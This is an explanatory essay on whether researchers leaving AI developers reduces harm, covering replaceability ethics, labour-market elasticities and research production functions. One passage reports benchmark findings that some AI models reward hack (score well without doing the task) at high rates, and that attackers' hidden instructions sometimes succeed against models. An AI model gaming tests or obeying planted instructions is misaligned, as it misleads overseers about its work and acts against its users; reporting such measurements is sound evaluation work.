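# Does it make AI safer when large technology companies lose researchers?

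## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

A talent drain is a sustained loss of skilled staff from a company, whether or not the company hires others. In artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase usually refers to researchers and engineers leaving a developer, a company or other organization that builds advanced AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best-known developers. They recruit from the same small pool of specialists, who often move among them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading companies as one ecosystem whose members invest in one another, buy one another's services and hire one another's staff.

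Some people welcome researchers' departures from companies with a poor record on safety or privacy, because they expect a company with less talent to do less harm. Yoshua Bengio (2026) goes further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* and asks safety-minded staff to leave all the leading developers. Critics reply that the company will hire replacements, that the departing researchers will build the same technology for someone else, or that the people who leave are those most likely to object to a dangerous plan.

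### The chain of reasoning

The case for welcoming a departure rests on five claims:

1. A researcher leaves the company.
2. The company does not fully replace the person.
3. The company's work slows.
4. The slowed work would have done harm.
5. The leaver does not cause equal harm elsewhere.

The work in question is usually capabilities work, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more able. A rough formula shows how the claims combine:

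harm avoided = (s × u × e × h) − d

Here, s is the leaver's share of the company's research effort, in percent. The unreplaced share, u, is the fraction of the leaver's contribution that the company does not recover by hiring or reassigning someone else. The elasticity, e, is the percentage change in research speed when research effort changes by one percent. The term h is the harm that one percent of the company's research would do. The last term, d, is the harm from displacement, which is the transfer of a leaver's work and its risks to another developer.

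Suppose a researcher who supplies 1 percent of the effort leaves, the company recovers 80 percent of that effort (so u is 0.2), and e is 0.5. Research then slows by 0.1 percent, a tenth of the researcher's share of the effort.

The terms inside the brackets are multiplied together, so there is no benefit if any of them is zero. If the company finds an equally good substitute, u is zero. Where compute (the computing power for training, testing and running AI models) determines the pace of research, e is small, because the remaining staff can run nearly as many experiments as before. If the leaver worked on something harmless, h is zero. Displacement is then subtracted, and if it exceeds the product in the brackets, the departure adds to the total danger. The departure also adds to the danger if h is negative, which happens when the leaver did safety work (research, testing and policy work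 to prevent AI systems from causing harm), because slowing that work makes harm more likely.

Much of the dispute is about replaceability, or how far a company makes up for a departure. One reader of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online plea to resign, objected that the replacement would probably be almost as good at research and care far less about the risk of extinction. That would reduce u and raise h for everything the newcomer works on. Supporters of quitting answer that skilled researchers are not interchangeable, so the company loses time even if it finds someone willing to take the job.

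At most, a slowdown postpones a dangerous model. The delay prevents harm only if somebody uses the time, for instance to make the model safer or to pass rules for it.

### Three reasons to welcome a departure

The formula fits the slowdown version of the argument, in which a drain slows a harmful company. This version depends on all five claims. It is most plausible when people leave the dangerous line of work altogether. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists moving people and funding from very large models to other projects as one way to slow dangerous AI. In that case, displacement is close to zero.

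In the transfer version, a drain moves talent to a more careful company. The claim is that even if the researchers continue exactly the same work, it does less harm under the new employer's rules. This version doesn't depend on AI research slowing down overall, but it requires a trustworthy ranking of companies by carefulness. It fails if the extra talent mainly helps the careful company build dangerous systems sooner.

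The pressure version of the argument is that departures can change what the company does next. Managers who fear losing more people may change a policy, and a public resignation may alert regulators or customers. This can happen even if the company fills the vacancy quickly. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and objecting from within it "voice". Someone who resigns with an open letter does both.

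The three versions can lead to different conclusions about the same departure. Take a capabilities researcher who leaves Google for Anthropic, as the Nobel laureate John Jumper did in 2026. Under the slowdown version, faster work at Anthropic may offset nearly all of the gain from slower work at Google. Under the transfer version, the move improves safety if Anthropic is the more careful of the two. Under the pressure version, the move probably counts for little. Axios lists pay, access to computing power and influence over what gets built among the motives for such moves, so a company that wants to stop them has reason to offer more money and computing power, but no particular reason to change its safety policy.

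A safety researcher who resigns in public and takes up writing is nearly the reverse case. Capabilities work continues at the same pace with one fewer internal critic, so the departure is a loss under the slowdown version. No other developer gains the person's skills. But this kind of departure may be the most effective at creating pressure. A capabilities researcher who quietly retrains as a schoolteacher does the most for a slowdown and almost nothing for the other two causes.

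### Who leaves, and for where

A count of resignations is therefore not very informative unless it is broken down by the work people did. The slowdown version of the argument applies most obviously to capabilities researchers. Safety researchers test models, study how to control them and argue over release decisions. If they leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, that is selective departure, meaning that the people who leave differ from those who stay. Product staff build and run the services people already use, including advertising systems and privacy settings, so their absence affects those services more than future models.

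Capabilities work and safety work are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is used to make models behave as intended, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. A researcher who worked on it could describe the work as either, so h may be positive or negative for the same person, depending on which use mattered more.

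How much risk moves with a departing researcher depends on where they go. Displacement is likely to be largest when they join a rival developer, which can put them to work at once on similar models with similar amounts of compute. A start-up usually has less compute, though it may grow into another competitor, and its people may not stay. For example, Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, left it in 2026 and reportedly returned to OpenAI.

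Independent bodies such as universities, non-profit testers and government institutes can use the same skills to check what developers build. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as AI companies draw professors and students out of universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern the companies' products. If so, a researcher who returns to a university brings a benefit that the slowdown formula leaves out. Someone who leaves AI entirely does not carry the risk to another employer, but the field loses a person who might have done safety work.

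### What counts as a poor record

This argument assumes that people can tell a harmful company from a careful one. A "poor record" can refer to a company's policies, its models' behaviour, or its past treatment of users, and a company may do well on one and badly on another.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on large-scale risks, grades AI companies' practices twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. They gave each company a letter grade in each domain, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32) and the Chinese developers Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the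 French company Mistral (0.33) failed.

These grades favor companies that disclose more, because the institute relies mainly on public evidence and a voluntary survey. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and the institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot verify what companies report. It concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture, which would suffer first if many concerned staff left.

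Privacy has little effect on the overall score. It is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so it would make up about 2 percent of the score if a reviewer weighted the indicators equally.

A more serious problem for the transfer version is that a grade for good practice does not measure how dangerous a company's research is. Mistral came last, but its research is not necessarily the most dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the table, yet both received only a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for systems at least as capable as humans. Several reviewers described these two companies as racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. A researcher who moves up the ranking may therefore be moving to a company whose research carries more risk.

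The scores also don't show how safely a particular model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions. Measuring that requires testing the models. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate of reward hacking was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument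 that such small-scale cheating matters because models learn the habit in training and may carry it into settings where more is at stake.

The ranking changes with the test. When Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material the models had to read, two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, resisted best; attackers succeeded against them only 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time. The choice of scenarios also matters. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives much higher cheating rates from CheatBench, a test run by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group: 11 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best result, and 78 percent for Grok. Gray Swan had put Opus 5.5 at 4.1 percent, behind four OpenAI models. Grok cheated often in both tests, but a different model came first in each, so the tests are better at picking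 out a bad performer than at ranking the good ones.

Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes, in *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, reports that Gray Swan provides security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings.

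For privacy, the most detailed evidence comes from regulators. In July 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator. The FTC (2019) called it the largest penalty ever imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy. The penalty was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and the settlement included a 20-year order. The commissioners approved it by three votes to two. Because Facebook settled, the allegations never went to trial.

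| Measure | What it covers | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Company policies and practices, with some model tests and incidents | Anthropic 2.66, Meta 1.32, xAI 0.65 | Undisclosed practices, most of privacy, the danger of the research itself |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker, Gray Swan, December 2026 | Behaviour of individual models in set tests | Cheating rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 | Decisions by managers, unreleased models, behaviour outside the scenarios |
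| Facebook privacy order, FTC, July 2019 | Alleged mishandling of personal data | $5 billion penalty and a 20-year order | Later conduct, companies that no regulator has investigated, risks from new AI models |

### Harm from new research and harm from running products

The Facebook case also shows why a poor privacy record is a weak reason to welcome the loss of researchers. The FTC's central charge concerned an ordinary feature of the service. When someone installed an app, Facebook let the app's developer collect data about that person's friends, even friends who had chosen restrictive privacy settings. In 2012 Facebook displayed a warning about this on its main settings page, but allegedly removed it four months after an earlier FTC order became final. In April 2014 the company announced it would end the practice, but the FTC alleges that some sharing continued until at least June 2018.

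None of this required a new discovery. The data flowed because of existing settings and business rules, and it would have done so even if every researcher had resigned in 2014. Even the charge about facial recognition, which did come out of research, concerned a default setting. Facebook had turned the feature on for tens of millions of users while its data policy suggested that they would have to opt in.

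New research can create dangers that did not exist before. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. This danger began when somebody built a model that capable, and a slower developer would have created it later. The slowdown version of the argument applies to cases like this. It applies much less to the lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or to the use of xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people, because those harms come from products that the public can already use.

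Some decisions fall between the two. The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that she feared a business built on what users confide about illness, relationships and work would create incentives to manipulate them. Selling advertisements against conversations a company already holds takes product engineers and a sales force, so losing one researcher does little to delay it. Her resignation, which she announced in *The New York Times*, makes more sense as pressure on the company.

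Losing staff can even prolong the harm from a product already in use, because the company needs people to fix it. Under the 2019 order, Facebook must review the privacy effects of every new or modified product before launch, police the outside apps that use its data, and scan its systems for unencrypted passwords. If the engineers who do that work leave and the company is slow to replace them, a faulty product stays in use longer.

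## How far a company can replace the people it loses

In *Utilitarianism for and against*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined a chemist named George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George is in poor health, and his wife supports the family with a job that puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the work along faster. He wants George to have the job partly because the other chemist's zeal alarms him.

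In the slowdown formula, George's unreplaced share is below zero, because the laboratory gets more weapons research from his substitute than it would have got from him. Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges actions only by their consequences, would tell George to take the job and would find the answer obvious. He objected that this reasoning leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connected this idea with integrity, and thought that someone who treats their moral feelings as mere discomfort, to be weighed against other discomforts, has lost touch with part of who they are.

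Williams admitted that examples like this one arbitrarily restrict the available choices. He also made it certain that someone would replace George. A real employer may not know who else would apply, or how good that person would be.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover, another philosopher, examined the older chemist's argument in his 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (republished in Polish in the journal *Etyka* as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). His main example was again a weapons scientist who wishes nobody did such work and says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover noted that a hired killer could say the same. But Glover himself judged actions by their consequences, so he couldn't reject the argument simply by calling weapons work wrong.

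Glover began with actions that each make a very small difference. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a plate of a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. On the next, each bandit takes one bean from every plate and claims to have harmed nobody, since no villager would notice one missing bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Under what Glover called the principle of divisibility, each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm. The principle doesn't cover elections. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that votes beyond the winning one have no effect on the result. Research speed is more like the beans. Nobody would notice a departure that slows a company by 0.1 percent, but a hundred such departures slow it by about 10 percent.

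If a substitute would do exactly the same work, the scientist's choice doesn't make even a small difference. Some people reply that the scientist should ask what would happen if everyone acted that way. Glover found this no help, because a full description of the action has to include the equally qualified substitute, and the answer is then still that it makes no difference.

Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do something useful instead. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considered a scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as possible without getting fired, but he doubted that anyone could keep up that deception for long without it spreading to the rest of their life. An AI researcher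 who stays at a company to slow it down would face the same difficulty. Glover accepted that side effects may not outweigh the benefits of the job for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people choose careers that do good, turned replaceability into practical career advice. One of its founders, the philosopher William MacAskill, set out the argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). In his example, Sophie could save ten lives a week as a charity worker, but whoever took the post in her place would save nine, so by taking the job she saves one extra life a week. MacAskill applied the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie works as an engineer for a petrochemical company, and another engineer would have caused the same emissions, she adds nothing to climate change and can give away much of her salary.

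The comparison leaves out what the displaced engineer does next, which Benjamin Todd, another founder, addressed in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). The person who loses the job to Sophie takes a different one, displacing somebody else, and so on. The effect of her choice is the sum of the changes along this chain.

In 2015, 80,000 Hours retreated from the simplest form of the replaceability argument. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* still holds that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, but adds that it is very hard to know how much smaller. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or the best candidate may be much better than the next. And if half of a great harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a lot of harm. The organization admitted that it had at times used replaceability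 as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs, and apologized for being slow to correct the misunderstanding.

### Taking part in harm that would happen anyway

Even if a company could replace someone perfectly, that may not excuse the person for doing the work. 80,000 Hours argues that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. Most moral theories that aren't based only on consequences would support this conclusion.

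MacAskill replies that, at least for jobs less terrible than a hitman's, we should ask what the supposed victims would want. If Sophie's work for the petrochemical company leaves nobody worse off, and her donations leave some people better off, then everyone affected has reason to prefer that she take the job. He gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. On integrity, he cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research. Glover was also suspicious of people who avoid doing wrong themselves when others are likely to suffer for it.

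But we admire Schindler and Engels for what they did with their positions. Their examples don't justify doing the harmful work as energetically as anyone else would and keeping the salary. They offer more support for staying at a careless developer to do safety work.

In any case, the objection is about what the researcher ought to do, which doesn't affect how much the company loses. A person may be right to resign even if the company fills the post immediately, but outsiders would then be mistaken to expect the company to do less harm as a result.

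### The unreplaced share in a labour market

Supply and demand give a first estimate of that share. If pay rises by 1 percent, the number of willing workers rises by e_s percent (the elasticity of supply), and the number of workers employers want falls by e_d percent (the elasticity of demand). Both elasticities are positive.

Imagine a labour market that employs L people. One of them withdraws at every wage, so no amount of money would bring that person back. Employers who are now short of a worker push pay up by a small fraction, x. The higher pay attracts e_s × x × L new workers. It also persuades employers to give up e_d × x × L posts, because each worker now costs more. Pay stops rising when the new workers and the abandoned posts together make up for the missing person:

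(e_s × x × L) + (e_d × x × L) = 1

This gives x = 1 / [L × (e_s + e_d)]. Employment falls by the number of abandoned posts, which is the unreplaced share:

u = e_d × x × L = e_d / (e_s + e_d)

Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* instead uses the same fraction to show how workers and firms divide the gains when someone joins a labour market. In a comment on that essay, Todd estimates that one extra worker in a typical market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. If a worker left, employment would fall by an amount in the same range.

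For a single company with e_d = 1 and e_s = 4, the unreplaced share is 1/5, or 0.2. If the company has 1,000 researchers and 50 leave for good, it raises pay by about 1 percent, recruits 40 people and ends up with 10 fewer researchers.

For the whole field, suppose e_d is still 1 but e_s is only 0.5. The share of departures left unreplaced is then 1/1.5, or 0.67. If 500 people leave a field of 10,000, pay rises by about 3.3 percent, which draws in only 167 newcomers and leaves the field 333 people smaller.

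A single company can replace researchers more easily than the whole field can, because it can hire people who already know the work by paying slightly more than its rivals. The field has to attract people from other occupations or wait for students to finish their training, and a small pay rise attracts few of either.

The elasticities in these two examples are illustrative. According to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, economists have measured elasticities for few occupations, because doing so requires a change in supply that affects nothing else in the market. One estimate it cites, from Falch (2010), is an elasticity of 1.4 for the supply of teachers to an individual Norwegian school. If AI companies faced the same supply elasticity, with e_d still at 1, a company would end up with about 0.42 fewer researchers for each one who left.

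Demand also matters, because a rich developer racing its rivals may hardly reduce its hiring when pay rises. Meta's enormous pay offers in 2025 are a sign of this. The table shows what happens if e_d is 0.25.

| Labour market | e_s | e_d | Unreplaced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| One company that barely reacts to higher pay | 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| One company, with the supply figure for Norwegian schools | 1.4 | 1 | 0.42 |
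| The whole field | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The whole field, with employers that barely react to higher pay | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A company with a fixed number of posts and a queue of capable applicants replaces everyone it loses, so its unreplaced share is zero. 80,000 Hours gives the example of medical schools, where there are fewer places than qualified candidates. A market with only a few large employers, such as advanced AI, has a slightly higher unreplaced share than the formula gives. When such an employer raises its offer to attract one more person, it may have to pay its existing staff more too, so it stops recruiting sooner.

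The loss of a fifth of a post per resignation is an average over many departures. Most managers would fill the vacancy, and a few would leave it empty. If losing 1,000 people has an effect, the expected effect of losing one is a thousandth of that, even if a single departure usually has no effect.

In the example of the single company, most of the 40 recruits come from other employers in the field, which then have vacancies of their own. So when researchers leave AI altogether, the field loses about 0.67 of a post for each of them, but the company they left loses only about 0.2. Most of the shortage falls on other employers, some of which may be universities or more careful developers. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a drain will weaken one particular company. If the researchers move to a rival instead, the field loses nobody.

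### Rare skills, team knowledge and famous colleagues

The formula counts posts and assumes the people in them are interchangeable, which is a poor description of some research jobs. Kuhn describes firms, such as the trading firm Jane Street, that hire everyone who meets their standard. If a qualified person turns down such a firm, no rejected applicant is qualified to replace them, so the firm ends up with nearly one fewer worker. 80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion about GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has trouble finding people who match its very specific criteria.

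A reader of Kuhn's essay objected that the firm must have set its hiring standard somehow and will lower it a little as talent becomes scarce. Over time, the reader argued, the result will look much like ordinary supply and demand. This seems right for a developer that recruits engineers by the hundred. It is less convincing for the few people who have led the training of a very large model, because a company that lowers its standard for that job may hire someone who can't do it.

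A replacement may be less productive than the researcher who left. If the company with an unreplaced share of 0.2 hires successors who are 70 percent as productive as the leavers, it recovers 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, of what it lost. Its unreplaced share is then 0.44, compared with the 0.2 found by counting only hires and departures.

Most of the writing on replaceability is about whether to accept a job. Leaving a job differs from declining one because the company also loses what the researcher learned over years of working there, such as which experiments failed, why the training code looks the way it does and whom to ask when something breaks. A newcomer with equal talent has to learn all this, usually from colleagues who would otherwise be doing research. The unreplaced share is therefore higher in the first months after a departure than a year or two later. It can stay high for longer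 if a whole team leaves together, because nobody is left to teach the newcomers.

Researchers also choose employers partly for the colleagues. When a famous scientist leaves, some of the team may follow, and applicants who hoped to work with that person may go elsewhere. The company then loses more than one worker's contribution, so the unreplaced share can be greater than 1. Glover called this sort of process a spiral, and gave the example of a currency that people stop buying because others have stopped buying it. He warned that it is very hard to predict when a spiral will begin or how fast it will go. A company can sometimes halt one by hiring another famous scientist.

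### Whether a bad reputation makes hiring more expensive

If people avoid a company because they disapprove of it, the company must pay more to attract staff or manage with fewer. For this reason, MacAskill expects morally controversial careers to pay more. The most direct test would compare the pay of similar workers inside and outside an industry that many people dislike, such as tobacco or weapons. The best-known recent research instead looks for lower pay at employers that people approve of.

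In *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (2021), Krueger, Metzger and Wu matched Swedish records of private-sector workers to their employers and scored each line of business for environmental sustainability. Workers in the more sustainable sectors earned about 10 percent less, or about 9 percent less in the paper's 2022 version. They argue that some workers, especially younger and more skilled ones, accept lower pay because they care about sustainability.

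Different kinds of people may work in the two groups of firms, which could make a simple wage comparison misleading, so Krueger and colleagues also looked at how people's pay changed when they moved to a more sustainable employer. According to a 2025 summary of the study, they found that the gap was widest for white-collar workers and those with high cognitive skills, and that it had grown over time. They concluded from further tests that better career opportunities or a better work-life balance were unlikely to explain the difference. *Workers will accept lower pay at environmentally sustainable firms* (Clark, 2023) reports that people in the more sustainable sectors work longer hours, often 50 or 60 a week, which puts their hourly pay even further behind. However, the study measured wages, and motives have to be inferred from them. In the July 2026 version, Krueger and colleagues describe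 the gap only as "consistent with" their explanation.

Firms that went through an environmental, social or governance scandal typically raised wages by about 6.5 percent the following year, according to Clark. If the scandal caused the whole increase, the elasticity of demand (e_d) can be used to estimate roughly how much employment falls. A company that has to pay 6.5 percent more will employ about 6.5 percent fewer people if e_d is 1, but only 1.6 percent fewer if e_d is 0.25, in which case it absorbs most of the cost.

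Experiments are better at isolating the effect of reputation. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) ran two on Elance, a website for freelance professionals, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for little pay. She advertised real short-term jobs, randomly chose which workers would read about the employer's social responsibility, and recorded the lowest pay each worker would accept.

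In one experiment, the information only slightly reduced the average pay workers asked for, but the best performers, who would normally have asked for more than the others, gave up that extra pay. In the other, Burbano reports that workers who had read the message asked for 44 percent less for the same job. One possible reason is self-interest. Columbia Business School suggests in an account of the research that workers trust a socially responsible firm to treat them well. An online freelancer has little other information about an unknown client.

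A researcher with offers from several AI developers has much more information about them, including from friends who work at each, so an effect close to 44 percent is unlikely. The Swedish figures are a better guide, since they cover permanent jobs and show the strongest effect among highly skilled people. But they concern the environment, where people broadly agree on which firms are clean. AI researchers disagree about which developers are dangerous, and some join a company because they think it is the safest.

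The pay a company must offer also depends on the views of the last person it needs to hire, rather than on the average opinion of the profession. A developer that wants 500 researchers can fill every post with people who don't mind its record, if 500 of them are good enough. It can also offer computing power and influence. An employer that already pays far above the normal rate could easily afford a premium of 6 to 10 percent.

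A bad reputation should hurt a company most when it needs one of a few dozen specialists and several of them won't work there at any salary. Fewer candidates reportedly accepted Facebook's job offers after its 2018 privacy scandal, and that case is closer to this situation than the Swedish data or the freelance experiments are.

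## How much AI research slows when researchers leave

AI research needs people to think of ideas, write code and interpret results, and it needs compute to test every idea. A company left short of researchers still has its compute, so how much its research slows depends on how much the departed researchers contributed and how well compute can make up for their absence. The slowdown formula combines both factors in one number, the elasticity e.

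### People and compute in one formula

Economists often describe work that combines two inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For research it is:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research output, K is research compute and L is research labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is close to 0, people and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. When σ is above 1, a company short of one can make up for much of the shortage with more of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

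If a company has one unit of each input and equal weights (γ = 0.5), F starts at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). When the company loses 20 percent of its research labour, L falls to 0.8 and output falls by 11 percent, to 1 / (0.5 + 0.625), or 0.89. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Research labour, with compute unchanged | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
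|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent less | Output falls 11% | Output falls 11% | Output falls 10% |
| 80 percent less | Output falls 67% | Output falls 55% | Output falls 48% |
| Ten times as much | 1.8 times the output | 3.2 times the output | 4.3 times the output |

The results for a 20 percent loss are nearly the same because, with these starting values, losing the first 1 percent of labour reduces output by 0.5 percent whatever the elasticity of substitution (σ). The elasticity matters more as the losses grow. Once the company has lost 80 percent of its labour, losing another 1 percent of what remains reduces output by 0.83 percent if σ is 0.5, but by only 0.31 percent if σ is 2.

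When a company loses an ordinary number of researchers, the weight on labour matters more than σ. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a way to estimate this weight in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If a company spends efficiently, the last dollar spent on researchers adds as much to research output as the last dollar spent on compute. The elasticity of research output to labour then equals labour's share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third and σ at 1, a 20 percent loss of labour reduces output by 7 percent.

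A second estimate comes from a staff survey described in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which asked researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. The survey had 101 respondents, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the two losses would hurt a team equally and σ is 1, then 0.7^γ = 0.6^(1 − γ), which gives labour a weight (1 − γ) of about 0.41. Losing 20 percent of headcount would then reduce output by 9 percent. But the question was hypothetical, and people may be more willing to give up colleagues for three months than permanently.

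When research output falls, the improvement of models slows by a smaller percentage. In Whitfill and Wu's model (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025), a company's algorithms improve at a rate proportional to F^λ, where F is research output and λ is at most 1 because people working in parallel sometimes duplicate one another's work. If λ were 0.5, an 11 percent fall in output would slow the improvement of algorithms by 6 percent.

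Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, and that can continue after researchers leave. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year, while the compute developers use in training grows four- to fivefold. Measured in logarithms, algorithms supply about 42 percent of the combined growth. If a company lost 20 percent of its researchers and replaced none of them, its progress in algorithms would slow by 10 percent and its total progress by about 4 percent, leaving it about two weeks behind after a year. If it made up for four fifths of the loss, as in the earlier example with an unreplaced share of 0.2, it would be about three days behind.

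The calculation treats every researcher who leaves as average, which is wrong for someone who directs the largest training runs. It also assumes that the supply of chips keeps growing as before, but a company that loses its best-known scientists may find it harder to raise the money for chips.

### Two conflicting estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. During that time compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily a company can use compute in place of people, the more it should respond by buying extra compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared the logarithm of the ratio of compute to staff with the logarithm of the ratio of wages to compute prices, and took the slope as σ. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

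The slope was 2.58, which would make people and compute good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. As models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs more compute, so a company may buy more chips just to run as many tests as before. In this version σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs people and compute in fixed proportions.

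Both versions describe the same decade, in which companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The price of a unit of compute fell sharply compared with wages, so if the input is compute, companies seem to have substituted it for researchers. But models grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If the input is experiments, the same spending suggests that they don't easily replace researchers.

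The second estimate rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this could make their estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, leaving 90 percent for experiments.

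The first estimate isn't secure either. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, σ fell from above 1 (2.58) to below it (0.89). Taking account of the size of training runs changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. Their staff numbers also include operations and product teams.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They propose that developers give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then measure the results. Because this would be expensive, they suggest cheaper versions, such as varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

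Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI systems could improve themselves rapidly without more chips, and the answer depends on which estimate of σ is right. The choice of estimate matters less when a company loses researchers. With equal weights and σ at 2.58, losing 20 percent of research labour reduces output by about 10 percent. With σ at 0, output falls by the full 20 percent if the company had just enough people to use all its compute, and doesn't fall if it had people to spare.

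### SlowCorp

With so little data, some researchers have reasoned from imaginary companies. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) begins with NormalCorp, which resembles a leading AI developer of the near future and has 4,000 researchers and engineers, 10 million Nvidia H100 chips and a year to improve its algorithms. SlowCorp has one week and 800 people, none better than the median employee at a leading AI company today. It has 50 times as many chips, so both companies have the same total compute. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to make as much progress as SlowCorp makes in its week.

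They wanted to show how much automation could speed up research, so they add AutomatedCorp, which has the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, all as good as the best humans, working for 50 years on the same total compute. They argue that if slower and fewer staff would cripple a company, faster and more numerous staff should help it enormously. They expect AutomatedCorp to make at least ten times NormalCorp's progress, and their best guess is twenty times.

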